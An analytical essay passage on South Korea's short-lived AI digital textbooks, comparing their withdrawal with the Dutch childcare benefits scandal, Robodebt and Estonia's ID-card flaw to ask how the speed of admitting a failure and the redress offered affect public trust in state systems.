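In 2023 South Korea's education minister, Lee Ju-ho, announced that schools would adopt digital textbooks with built-in AI. The software would analyse each pupil's answers, adjust the exercises and show teachers which pupils were struggling. The ministry promised a textbook suited to each of the country's roughly five million pupils and hoped families would spend less on private tutoring. It planned to make the textbooks compulsory in mathematics, English and computer science, beginning with some year groups in March 2025 and adding others up to 2028.

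Parents objected to the AI textbooks before any child had used one. More than 50,000 people signed a petition in 2024 asking the government to postpone the plan, mostly out of concern about screen time, reading and concentration. Teachers complained that they had too little training and had seen the finished software too late. Companies were still developing the textbooks for much of 2024, whereas printed textbooks normally go through long trials.

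The National Assembly, where the opposition held a majority, first voted to remove the textbooks' official status in December 2024, the month President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and faced impeachment. The acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025, but the ministry dropped the requirement to use the textbooks and let schools choose for a year.

About a third of schools chose at least one AI textbook for the start of term in March, though the government had meant every school to use them. This figure is a poor measure of public consent, because schools made the choice under pressure from regional education offices, and parents and pupils had little say. In Daegu, whose education chief supported the plan, 98% of schools signed up, while in Sejong, the administrative capital, only about 8% did. Parents' views in the two cities are unlikely to differ that much.

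After the textbooks arrived, teachers and pupils reported mistakes, login failures and extra work. Lee Jae-myung, who had opposed the compulsory plan, won the presidential election in June after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. On 4 August 2025, five months after the textbooks' introduction, the Assembly voted 162 to 87 to reclassify them as supplementary material. Schools could still use them but no longer had to treat them as textbooks and no longer received guaranteed funding for them. The number of schools using them fell by about half in the second semester.

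The withdrawal was quick, but nobody had to admit a mistake. The ministry that had designed the plan defended it until a new government took over. Pupils lost some lesson time, but no family received a debt notice. The state had spent more than a trillion won, close to a billion dollars. Publishers had invested hundreds of billions of won relying on the official plan, and they protested that the state had broken its promise to them.

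No survey can isolate the textbooks' effect on trust in the South Korean government, because the country went through martial law, two impeachments of national leaders and a presidential election between December 2024 and June 2025. Opinions about the textbooks had also split along party lines before most people had seen one. South Koreans were still among the more hopeful about government AI in the OECD's 2025 survey, and the new president promised very large public investment in AI. The failure seems to have discredited the textbooks and the way the ministry imposed them, but not state use of AI in general.

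### Speed, redress and the spread of distrust

| Case | Time to admission or withdrawal | Redress | Effect on other state systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than two years from internal advice to a first admission, nearly four to the full findings | At least €30,000 per victim; still unfinished after six years | Closer scrutiny of other algorithms; commitment to paying tax stable |
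| Robodebt | About five years from internal legal advice | Refunds, two settlements and a public inquiry | Some suspicion of another agency, whose AI later won acceptance |
| Estonian identity cards | Six days | Free replacement of certificates; no known victims | Online voting continued to grow |
| South Korean AI textbooks | Withdrawn after five months without an admission | Schools could stop using them | No clear effect; support for other state AI continued |

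Early disclosure can prevent harm, and people may also respond well to honesty, but the four cases cannot separate these effects. Estonia was the quickest to admit a problem and has the best figures in the table afterwards, but nobody there lost money or a home. The Dutch tax office would have had far fewer victims if it had admitted its error within six days. A fair test would compare two governments with similar victims, one of which admitted the failure early and the other late.

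South Korea is the least useful case for comparison. The martial law crisis, the change of government and the withdrawal of the AI textbooks came within eight months, and the textbooks did not cause the first two. Any difference between levels of trust in South Korea and Estonia would mostly reflect South Korea's constitutional crisis.

The Netherlands and Australia are the most similar of the four cases. In both countries, a program or rule demanded money from people on benefits, made them prove their innocence and continued after an internal lawyer had warned against it. Courts and parliaments eventually forced a correction. No leading Australian case approved income averaging, because the government settled or dropped many individual disputes before they could set a precedent, whereas Dutch judges heard the cases and ruled for the tax office. Access to a court is therefore not enough to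 count as redress. The effect of these failures on trust is hard to isolate, because the pandemic also changed trust in both countries during the relevant years and the Australian surveys are three years apart.

Distrust did spread, but more among officials, judges and journalists than in the general public's survey answers. The OECD reviewed 200 government uses of AI and judged public resistance a possible obstacle in almost half of them, sometimes partly because of earlier algorithm failures, but it did not count people who refused. In the experiments on algorithmic transference, participants gave their views on the next system minutes after reading about the failed one. The public systems described here came months or years later, often with new rules and a person in charge of the decision, which may be why the effect looks weaker outside the laboratory.

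Differences between institutions in one country are easier to interpret than differences between countries. Dutch respondents were asked about parliament, civil servants and judges in the same survey, after the same pandemic and scandal. Between 2019 and 2025, the share who trusted parliament fell by 15 points, while the share who trusted civil servants rose by about one point. Civil servants had designed and run the benefits system, but most of the people who defended it in public were politicians.
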